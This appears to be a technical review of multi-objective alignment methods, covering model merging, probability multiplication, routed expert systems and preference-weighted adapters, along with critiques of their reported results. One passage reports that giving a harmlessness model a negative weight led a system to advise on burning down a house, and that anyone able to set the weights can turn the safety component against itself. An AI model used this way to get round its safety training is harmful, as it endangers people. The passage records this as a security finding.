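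The single-objective models show which objectives conflict. On Mistral, harmlessness training lowered the honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, and honesty training lowered the over-refusal score from 74.7 to 60.8. Yang and colleagues report that helpfulness training improves all three objectives, which is true of Llama 3, but on Mistral it lowered the honesty score by 1.6 points. They also acknowledge that merging scored lower than data mixing on helpfulness for Llama 3. Their explanation, which is plausible, is that the people and models who label preference data tend to reward helpfulness whatever the dataset is for, so all five task vectors affect helpfulness, each in a slightly different direction.

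To simulate new data arriving over time, Yang and colleagues also trained each model in three successive stages and compared the result with merging models trained separately from the original starting point. Training in stages gained 12.2% on Llama 3 and 0.4% on Mistral, while merging with RESM gained 14.6% and 2.8%. Training in stages is supposed to suffer badly from forgetting, yet on Llama 3 it beat every data mixture, which makes the mixtures look like a rather weak baseline for merging on that model.

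### Multiplying probabilities instead

In Multi-Objective Decoding, Shi and colleagues combine the models' output probabilities and keep the models themselves separate. They base their justification on the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that a model gives to a complete reply $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting model's probability. Training on reward $R_i$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ aims to maximise

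$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[R_i(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best possible model has a simple form:

$$\pi_i(y) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{R_i(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z_i$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi_i$, the objective is $\beta \log Z_i$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_i$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so $\pi_i$ is the best model. With $\beta = 1$, each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by about 2.7.

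Now replace $R_i$ with the weighted reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$. The same formula gives the best model for that reward, and because the weights sum to one, the starting model's probability can be split among the factors:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i R_i(y)/\beta} \;=\; \prod_i \left(\pi_0(y)\, e^{R_i(y)/\beta}\right)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

The final expression is a weighted geometric mean of the separately trained models. It contains neither the rewards nor the starting model, so anyone with the trained models can compute it. Shi and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers several penalties other than the KL divergence.

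Suppose there are three possible replies and the two objectives have equal weight.

| Reply | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Geometric mean, rescaled | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Partial answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The full answer gets the square root of 0.7 × 0.1, which is 0.265, and each of the other two replies gets the square root of 0.06, which is 0.245. Dividing each value by their total, 0.754, gives probabilities of about 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32. The partial answer gains most from multiplication because neither model gives it a very low probability, whereas a plain average makes it the least likely reply.

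Multiplying probabilities also allows one model to nearly rule out a reply. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer a probability of 0.9, the harmlessness model gives it 0.001, and the only alternative is a refusal. Multiplying with equal weights gives the dangerous answer a probability of about 0.09, while a plain average would give it 0.45. The effect weakens as the weight on harmlessness falls. With weights of 0.1 on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness, the dangerous answer's probability rises to 0.78.

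### Where the assumptions break

Real training stops well before a model is optimal for its reward. Shi and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If every model's log-probabilities are within $L$ of the optimal ones, and no model is further than $C$ from the starting model in KL divergence, the combination falls short of the best achievable value by at most $2e^C L$. The guarantee is therefore strongest for models that training has barely changed. With $L = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.54 for $C = 1$ and about 4 for $C = 3$. Both $L$ and $C$ are measured over whole replies, so an error of 0.01 per token can reach 2 over 200 tokens.

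The penalty also has to be equally strong for every model. If $\beta$ differs, the exponent becomes $\sum_i w_i R_i/\beta_i$, so a model trained with half the penalty counts for twice its weight. Multiplying a model's reward by ten has the same effect as dividing its penalty by ten. Reward scales are therefore still a problem, as in Q-decomposition, but a harder one to notice because they are set during training.

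An example from Shi and colleagues shows why some penalty is essential. It has two objectives and four possible replies. The first reply scores 1 on the first objective and −1 on the second, and the second reply scores the reverse. The third reply scores 0.5 on both objectives, which makes it the best compromise, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, each model learns to always produce the reply that scores highest on its own objective, so its probabilities can't be used to tell the third reply from the fourth. No way of combining the models can then reliably find the compromise. A penalty keeps some probability on lower-scoring replies, and the combination needs those probabilities to identify the third reply.

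The derivation assumes that all the models started from the same model. If they did not, the formula also mixes their different starting points, which the developer may not want.

### Choosing one token at a time

The derivation covers complete replies, which are far too numerous to compare, so Multi-Objective Decoding chooses one token at a time. Each model computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text so far. The system multiplies these probabilities using the preference weights and adds the token with the highest product to the text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut may reduce quality.

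Combining models token by token can favor an opening after which they disagree. In an invented example, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model each open a reply vaguely with probability 0.6 and carefully with probability 0.4. After the careful opening, both always give the same careful answer. After the vague one, the helpfulness model gives a full answer 99% of the time and the harmlessness model refuses 99% of the time. Taking the geometric mean over whole replies gives the careful answer a probability of about 77%, because it is the only reply on which the models agree. Taking it token by token leaves the vague opening at 0.6, and after that opening the system is equally likely to answer or refuse.

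This is the same mistake that makes an agent wait forever between two goals, here in the models' probabilities for an opening.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in a real model, GPT-2. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to find people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy", whose opening words suit either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 completions under a prompt that explicitly asked for someone who was both a physicist and an author. The whole-reply products had a correlation of 0.96 with those scores, compared with 0.09 for the token-by-token products.

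Their remedy is to write several drafts in parallel. A draft loses weight whenever the models have little probability in common for its next token, and the system periodically drops low-weight drafts and copies high-weight ones. In the invented example, drafts with the vague opening keep only a fifth of their weight at the next step, which restores the careful answer's probability to 77%. The method approaches the correct whole-reply probabilities as the number of drafts grows. Chan and colleagues used ten drafts on tasks such as arithmetic, sorting words and writing database queries. Multiplying the models' probabilities usually worked better than averaging them, and more accurate sampling mostly improved the results of multiplication further. They did not test alignment objectives, and every extra draft requires more computation.

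### How well multiplication works

Shi and colleagues used the simple token-by-token rule to combine LLaMA-2-7B models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It still gave better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups for every pair of objectives, and it improved the overall reward by 12.8% when all three were weighted equally. Joint training balanced harmlessness and humour better than the rule did. For summaries, multiplying probabilities generally worked better than both Rewarded Soups and joint training.

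They also combined three models that don't fit the derivation: a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. The coding model was trained on examples, without a reward.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Reasoning | Mathematics | Toxic output | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
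| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 26.2 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Mixture (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Mixture (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

Toxicity stayed very low in both mixtures, even with a weight of only 0.10 on the safety model, and reasoning was better than in any of the three component models. The coding score fell below that of every component when the weights were roughly equal, but rose above them all when the coding model had a weight of 0.75. Testing the models separately would not have revealed either coding result.

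The weights can be negative, which creates a security problem. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a harmlessness model a weight of −4. The harmlessness score dropped from −8.3 to −14.9, and the system enthusiastically advised someone who asked how to burn down a house. Rewarded Soups, given the same weights, just repeated one word. A separate harmlessness model contains the information needed to do harm, so anyone who can set the weights can use it to make the system's responses harmful.

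### Storage, running cost and guarantees

| | Averaging weights | Multiplying probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| In memory while running | One model | Every model, or one base model with several adapters |
| Work for each token | One pass through one model | One pass for each model |
| Changing the balance | Compute a new average | Change the exponents |
| What the models must share | Architecture and starting point | Vocabulary |
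| Guarantee | Approximate, for quadratic rewards | Optimal over whole replies, if every model is optimal and has the same start and penalty |

Three 7-billion-parameter models stored at 16 bits per weight take up about 42 gigabytes, and their average takes up 14. Adapters remove most of this difference in storage, but they don't reduce the extra computation, because each adapter changes the signals inside the network and so needs its own pass. For a company that answers millions of prompts with one fixed balance of objectives, the extra computation alone may be reason enough to choose averaging.

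Multiplying probabilities has stronger theoretical support than averaging weights. Shi and colleagues prove that averaging the weights of separately trained models may not produce the best model for a weighted reward, whatever coefficients the developer tries. The two methods coincide exactly when the models differ only in their final linear layer. Averaging the weights then also averages the scores that determine the next-token probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling.

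Multiplying the models' probabilities keeps the models separate, so an engineer can check which model gave a bad reply a high probability, or replace the harmlessness model without recomputing anything else.

Researchers now use both methods mostly as baselines for newer work. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) reports better trade-offs than either method on all three of its tasks, and Lee and colleagues' single model covered more of the trade-off range than Rewarded Soups on all three pairs of objectives they measured. In their basic form, both older methods apply the same mixing weights to every prompt, so the harmlessness component has as much weight for a request for a cake recipe as for a request for a bomb recipe.

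## Routing prompts among helpful, harmless and honest experts

A router can give the harmlessness component more weight for a bomb recipe request than for a cake recipe request. Three published systems, H3Fusion, TrinityX and AlignX, use a router to mix separate experts for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They are the existing systems closest to a model with one component per alignment objective. All three have versions based on LLaMA-2-7B that were tested on the same datasets.

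### Three fine-tuned models in one network

In *H3Fusion*, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three copies of LLaMA-2-7B, one on helpful replies, one on safe replies and one on truthful replies. They changed only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The attention layers, which carry information between tokens, stayed frozen and so remained identical in all three copies. H3Fusion keeps one set of the frozen weights and places the three feed-forward networks side by side in each layer, as a sparse mixture of experts. The combined model has 15.4 billion parameters, compared with about 20 billion for three complete models.

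The router in each layer scores the experts using the model's internal representation of the current token and runs the two with the highest scores. With three experts and a representation of 4,096 numbers, each router has only 12,288 weights.

The experts had never run together until Tekin and colleagues trained them jointly with the router on a mixture of all three datasets. Their results therefore can't show whether the experts would have been compatible without this joint training.

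They added two losses at this stage. A gating loss pushes the router towards the expert that matches the dataset a prompt came from:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_i t_i \log q_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers and $q_{ij}$ is the weight that the router in layer $j$ gives to expert $i$. The label $t_i$ is 1 for the matching expert and 0 for the others. For a prompt from the safety dataset, a layer that gives the safety expert a weight of 0.67 adds 0.40 to the sum, and a layer that gives it 0.25 adds 1.39.

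A regularisation loss penalises large weights in each expert, and developers can weaken a single expert by adjusting the strength of its penalty. When Tekin and colleagues applied the loss to the safety expert alone, the win rate for helpfulness rose from 70% to 74%, but the share of unsafe replies also rose, from 27.6% to 29.0%. In the version published in March 2026, Tekin, Ilhan and colleagues describe alignment as a controlled drift of the model's internal representations and report a 6.18% advantage over model merging.

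### Three datasets and three scores

Tekin and colleagues tested their models with existing datasets and scoring tools, and the two later systems use the same combination.

| Objective | Training data | Test prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Alpaca: 20,000 instructions with replies written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 805 other instructions | How often GPT-4o prefers the reply to text-davinci-003's |
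| Harmlessness | BeaverTails: safe answers to questions in 14 categories of harm | 3,021 other questions | Share of replies that a moderation model flags as unsafe |
| Honesty | Half of TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions | The other 409 questions | Share of truthful replies times share of informative ones |

The overall average adds the helpfulness and honesty scores, subtracts the percentage of replies flagged as unsafe, and divides by three, so a perfect system scores 66.7. One more unsafe reply per hundred lowers the average as much as one fewer win per hundred.

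Tekin and colleagues describe the honesty score as the share of replies that are both truthful and informative, but they calculate it by multiplying the truthful share by the informative share, which can give a different number. Suppose a model declines to comment on half of the questions and gives confident false answers to the rest. Half of its replies are truthful and the other half are informative, so it scores 25%, even though no reply is both.

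The table below gives the H3Fusion results, with averages recalculated from the individual scores.

| Model | Win rate | Flagged | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, no fine-tuning | 13.8 | 42.0 | 18.8 | −3.1 |
| Helpfulness model | 66.5 | 46.0 | 26.9 | 15.8 |
| Safety model | 59.9 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Truthfulness model | 6.8 | 3.2 | 41.1 | 14.9 |
| One model trained on all three datasets | 72.0 | 31.6 | 42.8 | 27.7 |
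| H3Fusion without the extra losses | 72.0 | 30.4 | 39.9 | 27.2 |
| H3Fusion with both extra losses | 74.0 | 29.0 | 42.1 | 29.0 |
| H3Fusion, best settings | 80.0 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 31.0 |

On average, H3Fusion and ordinary joint training both clearly beat the separate models. One jointly trained model, less than half the size of H3Fusion's mixture, did about as well as the mixture without its extra losses. H3Fusion's remaining advantage came from those losses and from a search for good settings.

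Even that advantage may be due to chance. Tekin and colleagues also tried two simpler designs, in which another model reads the three experts' replies and writes a final one. For these designs, the mixtures and the jointly trained model, they report win rates of 12, 44, 70, 72, 72, 74 and 80%. All are even whole numbers, which would be very unlikely with 805 test prompts and suggests that the judge compared only 50 replies per model. If so, the margin of error on a win rate of 72% is about 12 points either way.

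The moderation model flagged only 3.2% of the truthfulness model's replies, compared with 33% of the safety model's, but GPT-4o rarely rated the truthfulness model as helpful. A model can score well on safety by offering little help, so no single score is enough to evaluate it.

### One prompt through TrinityX

Kashyap and colleagues combine TrinityX's three separately trained adapters using two sets of weights, one fixed in advance and one that a router computes for each input. For expert $i$ with output $y_i$, fixed weight $\tilde\gamma_i$ and router score $z_i$, the formulas are:

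$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}, \qquad \alpha_i = \tilde\gamma_i\,\pi_i, \qquad \tilde y = \text{LayerNorm}\Big(h + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\Big)$$

Here $h$ is the layer's input, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.7, which gives the highest-scoring expert more weight than a temperature of 1 would. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a list of numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

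Suppose someone asks, "Will mixing bleach and vinegar get my bath cleaner?" A good reply has to suggest a cleaning method that works, warn that the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas, and be true. The scores and outputs in the following example are invented, and $h$ has three numbers instead of 4,096.

1. The system compares each expert's task vector with a reference task vector by taking their inner product, which is larger when the vectors point the same way. If the results are 5, 3 and 2 for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, dividing by their total gives fixed weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
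2. The router reads $h$ and gives the experts scores of 1.0, 1.7 and 0.3. The formula turns these into probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.
3. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives 0.122, 0.200 and 0.018.
4. The experts output (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), so their weighted sum is (0.24, 0.40, 0.04).
5. Adding $h$, which is (1, 0.5, −1.5), gives (1.24, 0.90, −1.46). LayerNorm turns this into (0.85, 0.56, −1.40), which goes on to the rest of the network.

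The router gave the harmlessness expert 67% of the weight, but the fixed weights give more weight to helpfulness and reduce that share to 59%. A developer who wants safety to dominate on dangerous prompts therefore has to check the fixed weights as well as the router. The final weights add up to only 0.34, so the experts have little influence here. Without the experts, LayerNorm would have produced (0.93, 0.46, −1.39). Training could compensate by making the experts' outputs larger.

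### Where the description of TrinityX breaks down

Kashyap and colleagues train TrinityX on a task loss plus two smaller terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.1\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Big) + 0.01\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prev}})$$

The last term discourages sudden changes in routing. If the router's probabilities at the previous step were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence in the example is 0.15, which adds 0.0015 to the loss.

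The middle term is the entropy of the router's probabilities. Kashyap and colleagues write that it encourages diversity among the experts, but in the published formula it pushes the router to rely on a single expert, because training minimises the loss. Entropy is 1.10 when three experts have equal weight, 0.83 in the example and 0 when one expert has all the weight. Encouraging diversity would require a minus sign in front of the term. The sign may be wrong only in the paper and correct in the code, but the two versions would route the bleach question very differently.

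The listed sizes of the experts don't fit the architecture either. According to the formulas, each expert takes in a representation of 4,096 numbers from inside LLaMA-2-7B and returns another of the same size. According to the training settings, each expert takes in 500 numbers, has a hidden layer of 128 and outputs 64. The 500 inputs are a TF-IDF vector, which represents a text by how often it uses each word and gives rare words more weight. An expert of that size can't replace a layer of the language model without extra parts that Kashyap and colleagues don't describe. The fixed weights are inconsistent too. In the settings, they start at 1 and change with each expert's loss, but in the formulas, they are derived from the reference task vector.

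These problems make it hard to know which system produced the published scores. They also matter for safety, because a router that uses only word counts could easily confuse a question about making chlorine gas with one about avoiding it.

### AlignX and its calibrators

In *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) introduced AlignX, which tries to correct the router's choices. They fine-tune a separate model for each objective, using training prompts with added instructions to be helpful, harmless or honest. They then compress each model's task vector and average internal activity into a list of 256 numbers that represents the objective.

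The compression can't work exactly as described. Its formula multiplies the task vector by a matrix with 256 rows and one column for each of the base model's 6.7 billion weights. That matrix would hold about 1.7 trillion numbers, over 250 times as many as the base model.

When AlignX runs, a router reads an internal representation of the prompt and gives each expert a probability. Two calibrators then score the experts. Calibration usually means making a model's stated probabilities match how often things actually happen, as Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*. AlignX's calibrators instead measure geometric patterns. The fractal calibrator counts the clusters $N$ in an expert's features and computes

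$$\text{FD} = \frac{\log N}{\log(1/\epsilon)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, 20 clusters give a fractal score of 1 and 400 clusters give a score of 2. The natural calibrator groups the expert's activity for each token and measures the similarity within each group. AlignX multiplies the fractal score by 0.6 and the similarity score by 0.4, adds them, and converts the totals into weights that sum to one.

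In an invented example, three experts have fractal scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.9 and similarity scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Their totals are 0.80, 0.76 and 0.78, which give final weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The final blend doesn't use the router's probabilities, so the weights could be nearly equal even if the router strongly favoured the harmlessness expert. For the fractal score alone to give one expert twice the weight of another, that expert would need about 32 times as many clusters as the other.

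It is also not obvious why an expert with more clusters should be the right one for a dangerous question. In the tests on LLaMA-2-7B, adding both calibrators raised the win rate from 91.9% to 92.5%, lowered the flagged share from 23.6% to 22.7% and raised the honesty score from 74.3% to 78.7%. These improvements are modest for the part of the system that is supposed to fix routing.

### Misrouting and axis collapse

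Misrouting means sending a prompt to the wrong expert or mixing the experts in the wrong proportions. A router that classified the bleach question only as a request for cleaning advice might give the helpfulness expert nearly all the weight. The harmlessness expert would then contribute almost nothing to the reply, even if it had passed every test on its own.

H3Fusion's gating loss reduces this risk for prompts that resemble one of the three datasets, but it defines the right expert as the one trained on the prompt's dataset. Such a label can't represent the bleach question, which needs all three experts. Even with the gating loss, H3Fusion's routers mostly sent TruthfulQA questions to the helpfulness and safety experts. The honesty score did not fall, perhaps because those experts had also learned to answer truthfully during joint training.

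Training the router and the experts together can also cause misrouting. Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a series of tasks with LoRA experts. In these models, the router's choices of expert can drift away from the specialisations that the experts developed earlier. Freezing the experts would stop them from adding to this mismatch, but would also stop them from adapting to one another.

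Kashyap and colleagues use "axis collapse" for a broader failure, in which the objectives, or axes, conflict when the system runs. It includes catastrophic forgetting and misrouting. As evidence, they plot the internal features of two fine-tuned models. The helpfulness model keeps the features for the three objectives apart, while the honesty model mixes them.

The name covers forgetting, misrouting and overlapping features, which need different solutions. Putting separate modules on a frozen base prevents forgetting during training, but makes misrouting possible when the finished system runs. Overlapping features are not necessarily a fault, since a question about bleach, for example, involves both safety and truth.

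Developers also need to distinguish misrouting from weak experts. Kashyap and colleagues list some of TrinityX's failures under each objective, including its answers to a question about what to do about a smell of gas at home. The harmlessness answer suggested that a confident user could tighten the connection, the honesty answer said the problem could usually wait until morning, and the helpfulness answer left out evacuating and calling for help. If these are the three experts' own answers, a perfect router would not have made the reply safe.

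*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) tests the router and the experts separately. Each expert rewrites a draft reply to remove one of six kinds of harm. The experts did well, but so did the ordinary Granite 3.3 models they were based on. The paper also acknowledges that an expert focused on one kind of harm might not account for whether its reply is relevant to the prompt.

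### Comparing the finished systems

On LLaMA-2-7B, the complete versions of the three systems have these scores, with averages recalculated from the other three columns:

| System | Win rate | Flagged | Honesty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3Fusion | 80.0 | 28.8 | 41.7 | 31.0 |
| TrinityX | 96.8 | 30.0 | 98.7 | 55.1 |
| AlignX | 91.2 | 29.4 | 91.1 | 51.0 |

The newer systems score much higher on honesty and higher on helpfulness, but they are no safer. Kashyap and colleagues report a 33.9% improvement in safety for TrinityX, but the complete system had a slightly higher share of flagged outputs than H3Fusion.

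With harmlessness tuning alone, TrinityX reduced the flagged share from 41.0% to 23.1%. The complete system had a flagged share of 30.0%, so it kept about three fifths of the gain. AlignX kept a similar share. Both kept more than Wang and colleagues' best merge, which kept a third, but improving the other two objectives still undid some of the gain in harmlessness.

AlignX's headline results are a 171.5% higher win rate, 110.1% higher honesty and 4.3% fewer safety violations. These closely match the differences between two rows labelled "base model" (171.6%, 110.4% and 4.3%), where the win rate is 37.45 for AlignX and 13.79 for H3Fusion. The 13.79 comes from LLaMA-2-7B before Tekin and colleagues fine-tuned it. Kashyap and colleagues present the 37.45 as the result of AlignX's fine-tuning stage, but if it also came from an unmodified LLaMA-2-7B, the gain would reflect only a difference in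 how the two groups ran the test. AlignX's win rate is 14% higher than that of the complete H3Fusion system.

AlignX does not clearly improve on TrinityX either. After tuning for helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty alone on LLaMA-2-7B, AlignX has recalculated averages of 31.9, 44.6 and 45.4, while TrinityX has 32.1, 46.2 and 48.8. The complete TrinityX system has the higher average on every base model except DeepSeek-7B, though AlignX has a slightly lower flagged share on all four. For DeepSeek-7B, the AlignX results table gives a win rate of 97.1%, but the paper's text gives 92.1%, which is the system's score on a different test.

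The honesty score of 98.7% may reflect training on the test questions. It means only five or six failures on 409 questions, which is remarkable for a 7-billion-parameter model. Tekin and colleagues paired half of TruthfulQA's questions with their answers to make 1,425 training examples, and they note that the whole dataset yields 5,678. Kashyap and colleagues write that they expanded their training set to 5,678 examples for TrinityX, and they give the same number for AlignX. If they used the pairs from the whole dataset, they trained both models on the test questions, but their description is too brief to tell. On HoneSet, a separate set of 930 prompts, TrinityX's honesty score on LLaMA-2-7B was 66.1%.

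TrinityX's comparisons also raise doubts about separate training. Kashyap and colleagues tested six versions of the system with their task vectors and six with ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that task vectors consistently help, but the average was lower with task vectors in five of the six pairs. They also credit task vectors with raising the honesty score from 78.4% to 93.9%, but their table lists 93.9% as the score without task vectors.

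The efficiency claims are no better supported. Kashyap and colleagues report that AlignX reduces memory use and response time by over 35% compared with earlier mixtures. However, their table lists a response time of 3.8 seconds for AlignX and 3.6 for H3Fusion, and gives no memory figure for H3Fusion. They report about 1.7 gigabytes of memory for AlignX, although LLaMA-2-7B alone needs about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The model's download page on Hugging Face, *AlignX*, lists a graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory as a requirement. The code there also applies a safety filter, which is not part of the published method, to the model's replies. Tests of the download would need the filter switched off to show how much the harmlessness expert contributes.

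### Prompts that need more than one expert

The shared tests measure each objective on its own dataset. Alpaca prompts are mostly ordinary requests, so a system can do well on them without recognising danger. On BeaverTails, the moderation model checks only whether a reply is unsafe, so a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A router could do well on all three tests by identifying which dataset a prompt comes from and sending it to the matching expert, which would be useful but isn't the skill that the bleach question requires.

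Scoring the same reply on several objectives is a simple improvement. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, rates each reply to a BeaverTails prompt with two models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A refusal then scores higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness.

Among the tests of TrinityX and AlignX, HoneSet comes closest to testing how they handle conflicting objectives, because its prompts set honesty against helpfulness. AlignX on LLaMA-2-7B had a win rate of 84.7% and an honesty score of 87.6%, so it can apparently be both helpful and honest on this kind of prompt. However, HoneSet was not designed to set either objective against harmlessness, and developers need prompts with those conflicts to test whether the components are compatible.

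The experiments are also old by the standards of late 2026. The four base models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the helpfulness test compares replies with those of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022. A current model would win that comparison almost every time without special experts. Nobody has published a test of this design on a current model, so it is unknown whether routing would help one.

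## Adjusting the balance to a stated preference

H3Fusion, TrinityX and AlignX give users no way to set how much each objective counts. A chemistry teacher and a parent might want different balances of detail and caution in an answer to the same question about bleach. Other systems accept a preference vector when the model runs, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and adjust the mixture of experts to match. The experts stay frozen, so a new preference needs no retraining. The simplest method, used by Rewarded Soups and Multi-Objective Decoding, is to take the preference vector itself as the mixing weights, while newer systems try to find better weights.

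### Compromises that weighted sums miss

Maximising a weighted sum of the objectives misses compromises wherever the Pareto front bends inwards. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness. If the weights add up to 1, the middle policy's weighted sum is always 0.4, while at least one of the other two has a sum of 0.5 or more, so no weighting selects the middle policy.

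The Tchebyshev rule can select it. The rule starts from an ideal point that combines the best score available on each objective, here (1, 1). It multiplies each policy's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_i\; w_i\,\big(r_i^{*} - r_i(\pi)\big)$$

Here $r_i^{*}$ is the ideal score on objective $i$ and $r_i(\pi)$ is the policy's score. With equal weights, the two rules give these results:

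| Policy | Weighted sum | Weighted shortfalls | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 |

The Tchebyshev rule chooses the middle policy when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. Like a weighted sum, it needs scores on a common scale.

A system that flips a coin between the other two policies averages 0.5 on both objectives, which beats the middle policy's 0.4. Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front if a system can mix its policies freely like this, though they regard that as an idealisation for a single model. The coin flip does better even under the Tchebyshev rule, with a largest weighted shortfall of 0.25. But average scores don't show what each person receives. Someone who asks about a safe dose of paracetamol would get either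 a full answer without warnings or a refusal, when a careful partial answer might have served them better. A developer who wants dependable compromises therefore has to look at the scores of individual replies as well as averages.

### How Hierarchical Experts works

In *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) use the Tchebyshev rule to train the routers of a system called HoE. They build the system in three steps, and a fourth happens when a user supplies a preference.

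1. They take the task vectors of existing models that other people have fine-tuned for one objective each. They compress each one into an adapter by keeping only the strongest patterns in each layer. An adapter of rank 256 was usually large enough. For a square layer with 4,096 rows, it holds about an eighth as many numbers as the full layer.
2. They merge the task vectors for an intermediate preference such as (0.5, 0.5) and compress the result into another adapter. The merging method strengthens changes that help several objectives and weakens conflicting ones, which a plain average of the adapters would not do.
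3. They freeze all the adapters and train small routers for further preferences, such as (0.7, 0.3). A router sits in every block of the network, where it uses the model's internal representation of the current token to set the adapters' weights.
4. When a user states a preference, the system finds the nearest preferences for which it has an adapter or a router. It then writes the user's vector as a weighted average of them and combines the corresponding adapters and routers in those proportions.

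For an input $x$, each layer with original weights $W$ then outputs

$$W x + \sum_j w_j\, B_j A_j\, x$$

where $B_jA_j$ is adapter $j$ and $w_j$ is its final weight.

Suppose a user asks for (0.6, 0.4), and the system has a merged adapter for (0.5, 0.5) and a router for (0.7, 0.3). The request is halfway between them, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If the router gives the helpfulness adapter 0.6 and the merged adapter 0.4 for the current token, the merged adapter's total weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and the helpfulness adapter's is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The router's weights can change with every token. In one example from Li and colleagues, the helpfulness adapter dominated the opening of a reply, and the harmlessness and humour adapters had more influence later.

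The selection rule in step 4 fails when the two nearest preferences are on the same side of the request. Suppose the system also has a helpfulness adapter at (1, 0), and a user asks for (0.74, 0.26). The two nearest preferences are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), and no weighted average of 0.7 and 0.5 gives 0.74. The rule must also require one neighbour on each side of the request.

In step 3, the strict Tchebyshev rule would train a router only on whichever objective has the largest shortfall, so training would switch abruptly between objectives. Li and colleagues use a smoother version that gives every objective some weight. For weighted shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.1, it puts 57% of the weight on the first objective and 43% on the second. When they trained with weighted sums instead, the policy often drifted towards the edges of the Pareto front, and training became unstable or collapsed.

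### Where Hierarchical Experts does well

In experiments with LLaMA-2-7B on pairs of objectives, HoE had better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups and Multi-Objective Decoding at every preference tested. On five of seven pairs, it also beat Rewards-in-Context, which trains a model to follow target scores in its prompt.

Li and colleagues then used Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets that none of the compared methods had trained on. On each dataset, they tested helpfulness, harmlessness and humour individually, in pairs and all together, for a total of 14 tests. HoE came first in 11 of them but did less well on the pairing of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table includes PAD, a method that adjusts a model's token probabilities during text generation. Higher reward-model scores are better.

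| Method | Helpful and harmless, P-Soups | Helpful and harmless, HelpSteer2 | All three, P-Soups | All three, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| PAD | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| HoE | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

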